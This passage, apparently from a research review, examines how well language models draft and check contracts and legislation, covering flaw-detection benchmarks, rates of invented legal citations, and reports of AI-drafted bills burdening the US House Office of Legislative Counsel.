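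Even so, the result suggests that a reviewer or another model could check a draft by requiring a quotation from the instructions for each important term. This should expose a cap that isn't in the instructions. It is less likely to expose a repair clause that is missing an exception, because the quotation for the basic duty will be genuine.

### From reading a contract to writing one

Extraction error rates can't be read as drafting error rates. Drafting could produce more errors, because a model may have only a few lines of instructions and has to find suitable wording for everything else, which gives it more opportunities to invent. In extraction, every correct answer is already in the document. But drafting could also produce fewer errors, because the instructions for a simple hire are much shorter than a commercial contract, and the models in *LegalHalluLens* had to answer all 41 questions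 in a single response.

All the contracts were also American commercial agreements in English. A model might do worse on a French lease, or better on a short consumer contract. CUAD has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen some of the contracts and even the experts' labels in training. If so, the rates could understate how often models err on contracts they haven't seen. Newer models may make fewer errors than the ones tested.

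A closer test would give a model a full list of agreed terms, ask it to draft a contract, and compare every term in the contract with the list. It could use the same measures of false acceptance and of added and missing conditions. Unlike extraction tests, it would also need a rule for routine terms that the list does not mention.

### Errors planted in finished contracts

Another way to create an answer key is to add flaws to a sound contract on purpose. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) did this in *Better Call CLAUSE* to build the CLAUSE benchmark, which is unrelated to the CLAUSE framework for classifying drafting prompts. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash add the flaws by rewriting passages in contracts from CUAD and from ContractNLI, a collection of non-disclosure agreements. The benchmark contains about 7,500 altered contracts with 23,955 flaws.

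Just over half of the flaws (12,448) are contradictions within the text. In one contract, "Content" originally covered text, music, video and software. The altered definition covers "only text and images", but a later clause still grants the right to perform the content publicly, which makes little sense for text and images.

The other 11,507 are meant to contradict American law. For instance, a duty to provide necessary accommodations for disabled employees becomes a duty to provide them "as deemed appropriate", although federal law does not leave this to the employer's discretion. Both groups contain the same five kinds of flaw: ambiguity, omission, inconsistent terminology, poor structure and direct inconsistency.

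A Gemini model then checked each flaw, using the text of the relevant law for the legal ones, and the researchers discarded any it flagged as weak. Three experts in language processing reviewed a sample and accepted 98.58% of the flaws in it. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.97 and 0.99. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and its maximum is 1. The paper describes the sample as 25% of the dataset but gives its size as 13,275, more than half of the 23,955 flaws.

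The high agreement is weak evidence that the legal flaws are real. None of the three reviewers took part as a lawyer, and the one legal expert involved confirmed only that the categories were realistic. One example changes a promise to act in good faith into a promise to "attempt" to do so, which supposedly conflicts with California's commercial code. A lawyer could object that the code imposes a duty of good faith whatever the contract provides, so the weaker promise breaks no law.

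### How well models found the planted flaws

Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which are now old. The models first had to say whether a document contained any flaw. On the CUAD contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected at least 90% of the flawed documents, but its overall accuracy was only 47% to 50% because it also reported flaws in most of the unaltered documents.

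In a harder task, the models had to identify the flawed passage and explain the problem. The table shows the share of planted flaws they missed when the prompt contained no worked example. Each figure is a simple average of the published rates for the five kinds of flaw.

| Model | CUAD, within the text | CUAD, against the law | Non-disclosure agreements, within the text | Non-disclosure agreements, against the law |
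|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 81% | 69% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 53% | 58% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 55% | 54% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 72% | 55% | 60% |

The models also flagged many passages without a planted flaw. These made up 76% to 86% of the passages Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged on CUAD, depending on the kind of flaw. Some of these flags may have been correct, because real contracts contain their own mistakes and the benchmark counts only the planted ones.

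Finding a legal flaw did not require much knowledge of the law. Many of the alterations replace a firm duty with a vague one, such as "shall comply" with "should make reasonable efforts to comply". A model can flag this wording as odd for a contract without identifying the statute it might breach. When the models had to name the law, even the best matched the benchmark's answer less than 14% of the time. Judge models usually gave their explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity, but the average score for completeness never exceeded 2.6.

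### Whether incoherence is easier to detect

The CLAUSE results do not show that models are consistently better at finding contradictions within a contract than conflicts with the law, although contradictions should in theory be easier to find because doing so requires only the document. GPT-4o-mini and Llama missed fewer contradictions than legal conflicts in both collections, Gemini 2.0 Flash missed fewer legal conflicts in both, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer contradictions in one collection and fewer legal conflicts in the other.

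A flaw that takes less information to find is not necessarily easier to find. To find the flaw in the definition of "Content", a model must compare the definition with a clause many pages later and detect that the two are inconsistent, whereas a vague legal duty can look suspicious on its own. The prompts also specified which of the two groups of flaws to look for, so the legal task was easier than it would be for someone reviewing an unfamiliar draft.

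Conventional software can find some contradictions more reliably if the contract is written in a form it can process. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) describes ContractCheck, a tool for agreements to buy a company's shares. The drafter builds the agreement from standard blocks of text, each with a matching logical formula, and the software checks whether all the formulas can be true together. It doesn't need access to the negotiations, but it works only on contracts made from its blocks.

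*Learning to Check Contract Inconsistencies* (2020) deals with a narrower problem in standard forms, where someone may enter different values in two blanks that should match. The conflicting hire periods in the excavator draft are an example.

The CLAUSE benchmark also leaves out the errors that are hardest to see in a draft, which are invented terms that contradict neither the rest of the document nor the law. A £100,000 liability cap that nobody agreed to could be one. The flaws it tests for contradict one or the other, so a model could score perfectly without being able to find invented clauses.

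### Comparing a contract with its source

To find an invented clause, a checker must compare the draft with the instructions or a template. One method uses textual entailment. A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the statement. Koreeda and Manning (2021) applied this to whole contracts in *ContractNLI*. For each of 607 non-disclosure agreements, they labelled 17 statements, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination", as entailed, contradicted or not mentioned.

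The last two labels correspond to intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. For example, the plant company's instructions contradict the ownership clause in the excavator draft but do not mention who pays for transport. Models that confuse these labels will either miss invented terms or raise false alarms.

Current models still make such mistakes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, tested ten systems on the 123 agreements in ContractNLI's test set. Accuracy ranged from 74% for a small Qwen model to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-6 Astra reached 82%. Choosing the most common label for each statement, without reading the contract, gives about 67%.

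Part of the remaining gap may come from how the researchers labelled the contracts. Koreeda and Manning's own model, which was far smaller and trained on ContractNLI's labels, scored 87.5% in 2021. It probably scored that high because it had learned how the annotators treated borderline cases, which the newer models had to guess, rather than because it understood contracts better than GPT-6 Astra.

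Systems with similar overall scores also made different errors. On a further 93 statements, one from each of 93 contracts, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 85% of the time when the contract did not mention the matter but only 66% of the time when the contract contradicted the statement. Jev, a system that chooses among fixed answers, was right 60% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second. Jev would therefore be worse at finding unsupported terms, which requires recognising that a source does not mention something. Only 13 of the statements contradicted their contracts, so the 66% and 92% figures are rough.

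Repeating the question did little to improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues put each of the 93 statements to four of the systems twelve times, with small changes to the request. Sonnet gave the same answer every time for 76 statements and was wrong about six of them, while Jev gave the same answer every time for 84 and was wrong about 17. Taking a majority vote among three answers changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Getting the same answer repeatedly is therefore only some evidence that a model is right.

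### Checking against a template in both directions

Narendra, Shetty and Ratnaparkhi (2024), in *Enhancing Contract Negotiations with LLM-Based Legal Document Comparison*, used entailment to compare signed contracts with a company's templates. All three worked at the bank JPMorgan Chase, and their system used GPT-4. It works in two directions:

1. The model splits each template clause into short statements and checks whether the contract covers each one. This finds omissions and changes.
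2. The model then checks the contract's clauses against the template's statements. This finds additions.

Both steps are necessary because the first doesn't detect additions, such as a new liability cap, and the second can miss omissions, even of half the template, as long as everything left in the contract has support.

The system correctly judged 96.46% of the statements in tests on 25 of the bank's supplier contracts. That figure is hard to interpret because the contracts are private and the people who marked the answers had experience with legal documents but were not trained lawyers. The paper also does not give a separate score for additions. If most statements in the template also appeared in the contracts, a system could score well overall while missing many of the differences that matter.

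Narendra and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on ContractNLI, where it reached 87%, but they left out every statement that the contract did not mention. Their result therefore does not measure how well GPT-4 recognises a term with no support in the source.

The second check would be less useful if the only source were the plant company's short email. It would label most clauses in the excavator contract "not mentioned", including routine ones about notices, and a reviewer would have to decide which needed the client's approval. Adding a template as a second source would shorten the list to the terms that appear in neither document.

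The instructions must still take priority, because a £100,000 cap that happened to be in the template would pass a check against the template alone.

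## Tests of whether models state the law correctly

A draft can match the client's instructions and template and still get the law wrong. Contracts often cite statutes, for instance to set the interest on late payments or to exclude a rule that would otherwise apply. Bills depend on existing law even more, because many amend earlier Acts. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a test of models on Thai law, reports that 55% of the 1,031 Acts Thailand's parliament has passed since 2002 amended or repealed older ones.

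A British bill might include the instruction: "In section 12(3), for 'six months' substitute 'one year'." This amendment works only if section 12(3) contains the words "six months". If the section number is wrong, the bill may change a different rule or none.

Tests cover the laws that a draft cites much better than the uncited rules that the drafter also has to know, such as the cap on deposits for rented flats in England. Software can look up a cited section number, but it cannot easily list every rule that a clause should have taken into account.

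### Five kinds of legal error

*Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (Hu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes five errors that models often make when answering legal questions, each of which has an equivalent in drafting.

| Error | Example in a draft | Does looking up the citation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong law name | A payment clause cites the "Late Payment of Debts Act 1998". The real title is the Late Payment of Commercial Debts (Interest) Act 1998. | Yes |
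| Wrong section number | A cleaning contract cites section 48 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 for the duty to use reasonable care and skill, which is in section 49. | Only if the reader compares the section's text with the clause |
| Fabricated provision | The excavator draft requires 14 days' notice under the "Equipment Hire Act 2011". | Yes |
| Irrelevant provision | The excavator hire relies on section 12 of the Sale of Goods Act 1979, which concerns a seller's right to sell. | Only if the reader knows that the section does not cover hire |
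| Advice contrary to law | A tenancy agreement for a £900-a-month flat in England asks for a deposit of three months' rent. The legal maximum is five weeks' rent. | No, because the clause cites nothing |

Many published error rates count only citations to laws or sections that do not exist, so they include the "Equipment Hire Act 2011" but miss the deposit clause, which could cost a tenant more.

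Hu and colleagues used a stricter measure on 1,988 questions about Chinese law, counting a cited statute as correct only if its name, number and content were all accurate. GPT-4o got 16% of its cited statutes right, and the best model the researchers trained for the purpose got 38% right. Both models are now old, but the low scores show how much an error rate depends on what the test counts as an error.

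### How often models invent law

In an early test, Dahl and colleagues asked models about US federal court cases and found error rates that ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Magesh and colleagues later found that the commercial research tools they tested hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The two studies used different questions and definitions of hallucination, so their figures do not show a trend.

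In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) compared models over time more consistently and used a task closer to drafting. They gave the same 92 prompts for court documents to eight successive ChatGPT models, each once the default for free users, and looked up more than 8,000 case citations in the results. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% from a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o and 6.57% from GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

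A citation counted as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference, so real cases that the model misdescribed were not counted. GPT-4o cited more obscure cases than GPT-3.5 did, so its low rate did not come from keeping to famous ones. The later rise has no clear explanation. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so the number of false ones may grow even when the percentage falls.

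The most recent results, from November 2026, are much better for the strongest models. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 33 models 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions and checked every section they cited against the Thai statute book. Without a search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Some small models that anyone can download did much worse. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53% of its citations, and OpenThaiGPT 8B, a model with extra training on Thai text, invented 24%.

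Across all the models, 16,209 of the 19,815 invented citations named a law that does not exist. The rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) objects to such counts because a real statute looks invented if it is missing from the database. Akarajaradwong and colleagues avoided this by leaving out citations that their database could not settle, including many to ministerial regulations, but this would also miss some invented regulations. Even so, the near-zero rates make it unlikely that the best current models often invent Thai statutes, even though models are probably trained on far less text about Thai law than about American or English law.

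### Real provisions that do not fit

Models can cite a section that exists but is the wrong one. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) tested whether three free models could name the article of a data protection law that governs a given matter, such as sending personal data abroad. The models named the right article 94% to 100% of the time for the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but 7% to 40% of the time for Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. For the Saudi law, they named a wrong article 60% to 77% of the time. Asking in Arabic rather than English made little difference.

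Alrajeh attributes the gap to training data, since far more has been written online about the GDPR than about the Saudi law. This fits the theory that models are worst at arbitrary facts that rarely appear in their training data. However, the models Alrajeh tested are weak by current standards. One of them, Nemotron 3 Super, scored 2.05 out of 10 from memory on the Thai questions, compared with 7.40 for Claude Fable 5.1. A stronger model might be much more accurate on the Saudi law. The sample was also small, because usage limits on the free services cut the planned 720 responses to 372.

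On questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong Saudi citations were within three articles of the right one. This is worrying for drafters because a reader who looks up such a citation finds a real article in the right law, perhaps on a related subject. The models also repeated some article numbers, wrongly citing Article 13 twelve times and Article 7 ten times.

Other questions had no correct article. Some asked which article of the Saudi law sets a deadline that appears only in regulations made under it, and the models named an article in six of nine responses. A bill drafter who made this mistake would try to amend an Act to change a deadline it does not contain. Two of four responses described the content of Article 32, which has been repealed. Asking the models how sure they were would not have helped identify the errors, because they gave a confidence of at least 80% for 91% of the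 wrong citations.

Strong models with a search tool also cite provisions that a court did not use. In the Thai test, commercial models found 69% to 88% of the sections the court had relied on, but the court had relied on only 36% to 61% of the sections they cited. The extra citations are not necessarily mistakes, since a judge may mention only the sections needed to decide the case. In a contract, though, an unnecessary reference to a statute can raise doubts about what the parties meant by it.

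Answer keys can be wrong too. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested research tools on unemployment law in the 50 states, using a list of statutes compiled by the US Department of Labor as the answer key. A tool called STARA scored 83%. When the researchers checked its apparent errors against the states' codes, they found that the department had missed many valid provisions. Counting these as correct raised STARA's accuracy to 92%.

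### What supplying the text cures

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) measured how much it helps to give a model the text of the relevant statutes. Three models answered 21 essay questions from the exam under three conditions: with the question alone, with sample answers to other questions added, and with both sample answers and the relevant statutes added. A legally trained researcher selected the statutes. A law graduate then checked all 3,016 mentions of laws and precedents in the models' answers.

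| Model | Question alone | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7% false | 30.8% false | 22.8% false |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% false | 17.6% false | 5.1% false |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% false | 11.5% false | 10.2% false |

Comparing the last two columns is the fairest way to measure the effect of supplying the statutes, because the sample answers are the same in both. The statutes cut the false share by 8 percentage points for o3 and 12.5 for Claude 3 Opus, but by only about 1 for GPT-4o.

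GPT-4o's low rates are less impressive than they look because it had fewer chances to be wrong. When given only the question, it mentioned about five laws or precedents per answer, compared with about 32 for o3. The law professors who marked the essays also gave it the lowest scores, 16 to 18 out of 100.

The percentages in the table combine laws and precedents, but across all the answers, 66.9% of mentions of precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of mentions of laws. The supplied material consisted of statutes, so many of the remaining errors may concern precedents, but the study does not give separate figures for each condition. In countries such as England, where much of contract law comes from court decisions, a drafter would need the leading cases as well as the Acts.

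Giving the models the statutes also improved their citations more than their legal analysis. The markers left optional comments on some answers. They criticized missing or incorrect statutes in 11 of 32 commented answers when the model had only sample answers, and in 6 of 36 when it also had the statutes. Criticism of how the model applied the law to the facts hardly changed, at 10 of 32 and 10 of 36. Claude 3 Opus's average score rose from 30.4 to 37.1 with the statutes, while the other two models gained about one point each.

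Models showed a similar limit when writing German law exam essays. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models the full text of 91% of the provisions cited in the official solution to each case. Scores rose by only 2 to 6 points out of 100, and the best of the seven cited only 41% of the solution's provisions. Supplying only the names of the provisions made almost no difference to the three models tested this way, so the gain came from the wording. The size of the gain is uncertain because other models graded the essays and no lawyers checked the grades.

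In practice, a model does not start with a perfect list of provisions. Zubaer and colleagues also tried several automatic search methods, which found between 3.5% and 24% of the provisions in the official solutions. The largest gain in any model's score was 4.1 points. One reason for the low figures is that a description of a dispute often shares few words with the statute that governs it.

Stronger models search better. In the Thai test, the five best models scored almost as well when they searched for the law themselves as when the researchers gave them the sections that the court had applied. They also had less to gain from searching. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10 from memory and 7.78 with search. When given the right sections, commercial models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers, depending on the model. The remaining mistakes were in applying the law,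 which retrieval cannot fix.

Six weak models did slightly worse with the search tool than without it, and four of them never used it. A product's search tool therefore gives no protection unless the model uses it.

A model cannot cite invented sections if it is allowed to cite only those a search has returned. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (2026) applied this restriction to a small model answering questions about Ontario's tenancy statute. The best version invented no sections, but it cited exactly the right ones for only 48% of the 27 questions. A tenancy agreement drafted this way would cite real sections about something else instead of sections that do not exist.

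Giving a model the statute's text matters most when a draft has to reproduce the exact words, as many amendments do. Zubaer and colleagues asked 32 models to recite the provisions that German courts cite most often and measured how much the output overlapped with the official text. Claude Opus 5 scored 90 out of 100, but 29 of the models scored below 40. Even a score of 90 is too low for an amendment that replaces particular words, because if the amendment misquotes one of them, the phrase it is meant to replace may not appear in the statute. *GRACE* found that two small models produced many more untraceable quotations from Canadian statutes when they did not have the text.

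### The right section from the wrong year

A database can contain the correct section but the wrong version for a given case. One of the Thai cases concerned a woman who died without a spouse, children or parents, and whose sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused her claim in 2014 because the Act did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model that relies on the current text will cite the correct section number but wrongly conclude that the sister should have won.

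Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open models either the text in force at the time of the decision or the current text. Using the current text lowered scores by 0.45 points out of 10 when an amendment had changed the rule at issue, but had no effect when only the wording had changed. The models mostly cited the same sections either way, so a tool that checks section numbers would rarely have caught the mistake.

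Drafters usually face the reverse problem, because they need current law from a model trained on older text. The experiment did not test this, but a model that relied on an outdated deposit cap would make the same kind of error, giving the right citation with the wrong amount. Bill drafters also have to account for amendments that parliament has passed but that are not yet in force.

Most legal tests would miss a model's use of the wrong version of a law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 tests from 19 jurisdictions and found none that graded models on which version they used.

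### Good prose with bad law

The Polish exam in public procurement law offers direct evidence that writing quality and legal accuracy can come apart, because the same examiners scored both in the same documents. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, report these marks for the written judgment:

| Model | Legal provisions (out of 30) | Language and style (out of 10) | Total (out of 100) |
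|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 7 | 37 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored no higher on provisions than Bielik, a much smaller Polish model whose text the examiners found hard to follow, so fluent writing was not a reliable sign of sound law. GPT-4.1 repeated provisions from the exam question, added irrelevant rulings, and analysed a legal problem that the case did not raise. The examiners said that the judgments had looked valid at first glance.

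The models had a research system that supplied statutes, past rulings and an official commentary, none of which the human candidates had. With the same system, GPT-4.1 answered 74% of the exam's multiple-choice questions correctly. Choosing the right rule from a short list is evidently easier than working out which rules apply to a set of facts and using them in an argument, which is what drafting requires.

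Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the three judgments, using the examiners' criteria and a correct analysis of the case. It gave each judgment 28 out of 30 for legal provisions. An AI reviewer can therefore overrate polished text, even when it has the correct analysis. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might mark more strictly.

The exam had only one written case, so it provides just three documents, and a score of zero does not show which model came closest to getting the law right. The Japanese results are similar and come from a larger sample. Example answers made the essays look more professional, and complaints about format fell from 10 of 36 commented answers to 2 of 32. But with these examples, Claude 3 Opus mentioned twice as many laws and precedents, and the share that were false did not fall.

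### From exam answers to drafts

Apart from the court documents that ChatGPT wrote, all of these tests use questions or exams. A model could be good at answering these and poor at drafting contracts, or the reverse. An exam taker has to identify the rules that decide a dispute that has already happened, whereas a contract drafter has to foresee disputes and choose terms that the law will allow.

The direction of the difference is unclear. Contracts cite far less law than exam essays, so they have fewer citations that could be false. But their most serious legal errors may involve no citation, like the three-month deposit, and a count of invented sections would miss those errors.

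Another limitation is that newer systems have replaced all the models in the Japanese and Polish studies. The Thai results show that the old rates are a poor guide to how the best current models perform, but the Thai test covers only statutes in one country. No comparable figures exist for how often the newest models invent precedents, which were the models' weaker point in the Japanese study.

None of the tests requires a model to amend an Act, although this would be fairly easy to grade. Software could apply the model's amendments to the current text and flag any that refer to a missing subsection or replace words that are not there. A lawyer would still have to judge whether the amended Act does what the sponsor wanted.

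## Reports from legislatures, law firms and courts

Laboratory tests cover only the draft a model produces. Reports from practice also show which errors people catch when they review, negotiate, sign or vote on a draft. The most detailed reports about legislation come from the United States House of Representatives.

### AI-drafted bills in the US House

The House Office of Legislative Counsel employs nonpartisan lawyers who turn members' policy ideas into bills. In August 2026, Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were sending the office bills written with ChatGPT and Claude. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarises the article, for which the reporter interviewed eight current and former officials who had dealt with the office. Four congressional staffers told Politico that AI use was becoming routine in the House.

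A person who has advised the office on AI said that its lawyers spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than they would need to write the bills themselves. This is one anonymous person's judgement, with no timings to support it, but it is plausible. Lawyers who start from the policy know why each line is there, but when they receive a finished text they have to work out what the sponsor wanted and then check every line against it. Mik expects the same problem with generated contracts.

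Warren Burke, who heads the office, wrote in testimony in March 2026 that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a person or a computer produced it. Some of the extra work therefore comes from receiving finished text of any kind. Chatbots add to that work by letting far more people produce text that looks like a bill.

Politico's sources complained about wrong citations, among other errors. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, said incorrect references to statutes would introduce "thousands of bugs into our legal system".

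Another source gave the example of a bill that defines "State" as only the 50 states, which can exclude Washington, DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. The wording is clear and consistent, and a sponsor might want that result, so a reviewer has to ask whether the exclusion is intended. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* also relays a concern that staff who use AI learn less about the issue a bill addresses. If so, they may be unable to answer the reviewer's question.

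### What a wrong tax term costs

Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI would miss whether money should be a "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant". Suppose a sponsor wants to give households $1,000 towards a heat pump. The bill could do this in several ways:

- A tax credit takes $1,000 off the household's tax bill. If the credit is refundable, the government also pays out any part that exceeds the tax owed.
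- A deduction takes $1,000 off the household's taxable income. At a tax rate of 22%, this saves 0.22 × $1,000 = $220.
- An exclusion keeps certain money out of taxable income. If an employer gives the household $1,000 for the heat pump, an exclusion saves the $220 of tax on it, but someone else has to provide the $1,000.
- A grant pays the household $1,000 directly.

The table assumes that the grant is tax-free and that the first household owes at least $1,000 in tax and can use the whole deduction.

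| Form of help | Gain for a household taxed at 22% | Gain for a household that owes no income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refundable credit | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Non-refundable credit | $1,000 | $0 |
| Deduction | $220 | $0 |
| Exclusion | $220 | $0 |

If a million households like the first one claimed the benefit, a credit would cost the government $1 billion and a deduction $220 million. A deduction is also worth more to people with higher incomes, saving $370 for someone taxed at 37%.

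A bill that creates a tax deduction when the sponsor asked for a credit has the same kind of error as a sale contract drafted for a client who asked for a hire contract. The bill can be well written, consistent and constitutional, so a reviewer can find the error only by checking it against the sponsor's instructions.

Ballou was predicting what AI will miss, and The Next Web quotes no text from a faulty bill. Current models can explain how a credit differs from a deduction. A more likely cause of the error is that the staffer asked for "$1,000 of help with heat pumps" and the model chose between the two without asking which one the sponsor wanted.

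TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) points out that people made this kind of mistake long before chatbots. It describes how Ward Hussey worked as the House's principal tax drafter for much of the postwar period. Members first discussed a proposal as a concept. Hussey then questioned the staff about their policy choices, the consequences and the alternatives. He and a colleague wrote the statutory language only after that.

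In the mid-1990s the House tax committee began to require legislative text before members debated and amended a proposal, so the text could come before the policy was settled. A staffer who asks a chatbot to turn an idea into a bill skips Hussey's questions altogether.

### Whether AI explains the rise in requests

Politico also cited a 72% rise in requests to the office. The figure comes from *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025). The office received 3,271 requests in the first 60 days of the Congress that began in 2023 and 5,623 in the same period in 2025. Burke did not attribute the increase to AI.

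The rise was also short-lived. According to Burke's 2026 testimony, as reported by The Next Web, requests in the first 13 months rose by only 5.7% between the same two Congresses, from 21,979 to 23,239. Excluding the first 60 days, they fell by about 6%, from 18,708 to 17,616. Members apparently sent requests sooner, perhaps because one party had just taken control of both chambers and the presidency. If AI had been the main cause of the 72% jump, requests should have stayed high as more staff adopted it.

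The number of bills was rising before chatbots were available. According to Burke, House members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–16 Congress and 9,709 in the 2021–22 Congress, an increase of 49%. ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of the later Congress. Bipartisan Policy Center (2026) mentions another possible cause of rising demand, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. Courts no longer have to defer to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, which gives Congress a reason to write more detailed ones.

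The number of requests is a poor measure of AI's effect because AI could make each request slower to handle without increasing the total. In 2026 testimony, Burke described the effect as mostly still to come, with the office "bracing for AI to expand our workload".

The office has limited capacity for slower reviews. It had 78 attorneys in 2025, so the requests from those 13 months come to about 300 per attorney. The attorneys' average experience fell from 15.5 years in 2018 to 12.1 in April 2025 as the office hired new people.

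To save time, the office now offers a "formatting only" service, which puts a client's existing text into the proper layout without any legal review. Burke explained that not all clients want a full review, and he did not mention AI in this connection. But a bill written by a chatbot could go through this service and look like the office's own work, although no lawyer there had checked its citations or tax terms. Burke described the office's mission as producing "clear, faithful, and coherent" expressions of policy, and formatting helps at most with clarity.

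### How far the errors get

Politico found no entirely AI-written bill that had been put to a vote in either chamber. This is limited reassurance, since a bill with a single AI-written definition would not count. One staffer also told Politico that staff who use AI often keep quiet about it. But most drafts are never introduced. The office prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023–24, and members introduced 10,564.

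In June 2026, a summary of an amendment from Representative Anna Paulina Luna reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it. Luna said that she had not used AI to write the amendment itself and that most staff use AI. The leftover words revealed that Claude had written the summary, which would otherwise have attracted no attention, but they did not show whether it was accurate.

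The Congressional Research Service, which writes nonpartisan analysis for members of Congress, tested six models over two years on summarizing, rather than drafting, about 1,000 bills. Fewer than 3% of the results met its standards, its director told a House committee, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

That figure is striking because a model summarising a bill can draw on the full text, while a model drafting one has to fill gaps. But the standards cover accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity together, so the figure does not show how many summaries misdescribed a bill. Some of the models must also be old by now. The director gave the figure while asking for $1.6 million a year for better models and specialist staff, and a higher pass rate would have made that request harder to justify.

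### The case for AI drafting

Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute told Politico that AI cannot draft legislation "that you would want to enact into law". But Wilson (2026), who works on government innovation at the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, asked House appropriators to fund experiments with AI in Congress, including at the Office of Legislative Counsel. According to TaxProf Blog, the trouble comes from making AI the only step between an idea and a bill. Staff might recover some of what Hussey's method provided if they used a model repeatedly to question a proposal and compare alternatives before writing the text.

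This proposal is sensible. In the tax example, the sponsor would have to answer the model's question, "credit, deduction, exclusion or grant?", before any text was drafted. But TaxProf Blog reports no trial of the method and says it would be hard to persuade lawmakers to use it.

In January 2026, a group of House conservatives released a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, which they drafted with help from a tool they call the "Byrd Bot". Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the group built the tool to generate text that complies with the Byrd Rule. This Senate rule requires every provision of a bill to affect the budget if the bill is to pass by a special procedure that needs only a simple majority. A tool built around one known rule has a clearer target than a general chatbot, and Senate officials would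 check the result. But text can comply with the Byrd Rule without carrying out the sponsor's policy, for example by creating a tax credit when the sponsor wanted a deduction.

The House's Comparative Print Suite, software that shows how a bill would change existing federal law, already catches some faulty amendments. If it cannot place a change with confidence, it returns an error instead of guessing, which is why Hershowitz says it does not hallucinate. An amendment that replaces "six months" in a section without those words should therefore produce an error. An amendment that adds a new paragraph to the wrong section might not, because the section exists and the software can insert the paragraph there.

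The office's lawyers have had less access to AI than the people who send them draft bills. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, told Politico that members and interest groups can write with AI while the office cannot use commercial tools. But in 2026 Burke testified that a group of the office's staff was evaluating Microsoft Copilot, partly for legal research.

### Why faulty contracts stay out of sight

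Contracts have no equivalent of the Office of Legislative Counsel, where one group of experts sees drafts from hundreds of clients and answers to a public body. Transactional lawyers see AI-written drafts, but because they owe their clients confidentiality, they can describe a faulty clause only in general terms. Nobody outside the deal can compare the clause with what the parties agreed.

Published judgments about a term that a model invented in a signed contract appear to be very rare, if any exist. Their rarity is weak evidence of how many such terms exist, because several things must happen before one leads to a published judgment. For the £100,000 liability cap in the excavator contract, the builder must first lose more than £100,000. The two sides must then fail to settle and take the claim to a court that publishes its decisions, and someone must discover that a model wrote the clause.

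Some made-up numbers show how much this filters out. Suppose 1,000 signed contracts contain an invented cap. If 5% of them lead to a claim above the cap, 10% of those claims reach a published judgment, and the model's role comes to light in 20% of the judgments, the result is

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1

For every reported case, there could therefore be a thousand faulty contracts. The case would also be reported late, since a contract signed in 2025 may not lead to a judgment for several years.

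The other side's lawyers are a weaker check in a negotiation than in court. A party to a lawsuit gains by exposing its opponent's mistakes, but a party negotiating a contract may gain by keeping quiet about them. For example, if the builder's model adds a cap that protects the plant company, the plant company's lawyer has little reason to ask where it came from.

In construction, the law can hide a drafting error. If a British building contract lacks the payment terms that the 1996 legislation requires, the government's standard terms fill the gap. The contractor gets paid under those terms, so nobody has a reason to investigate the draft. Many construction disputes also go to adjudication, a fast procedure whose decisions usually stay private.

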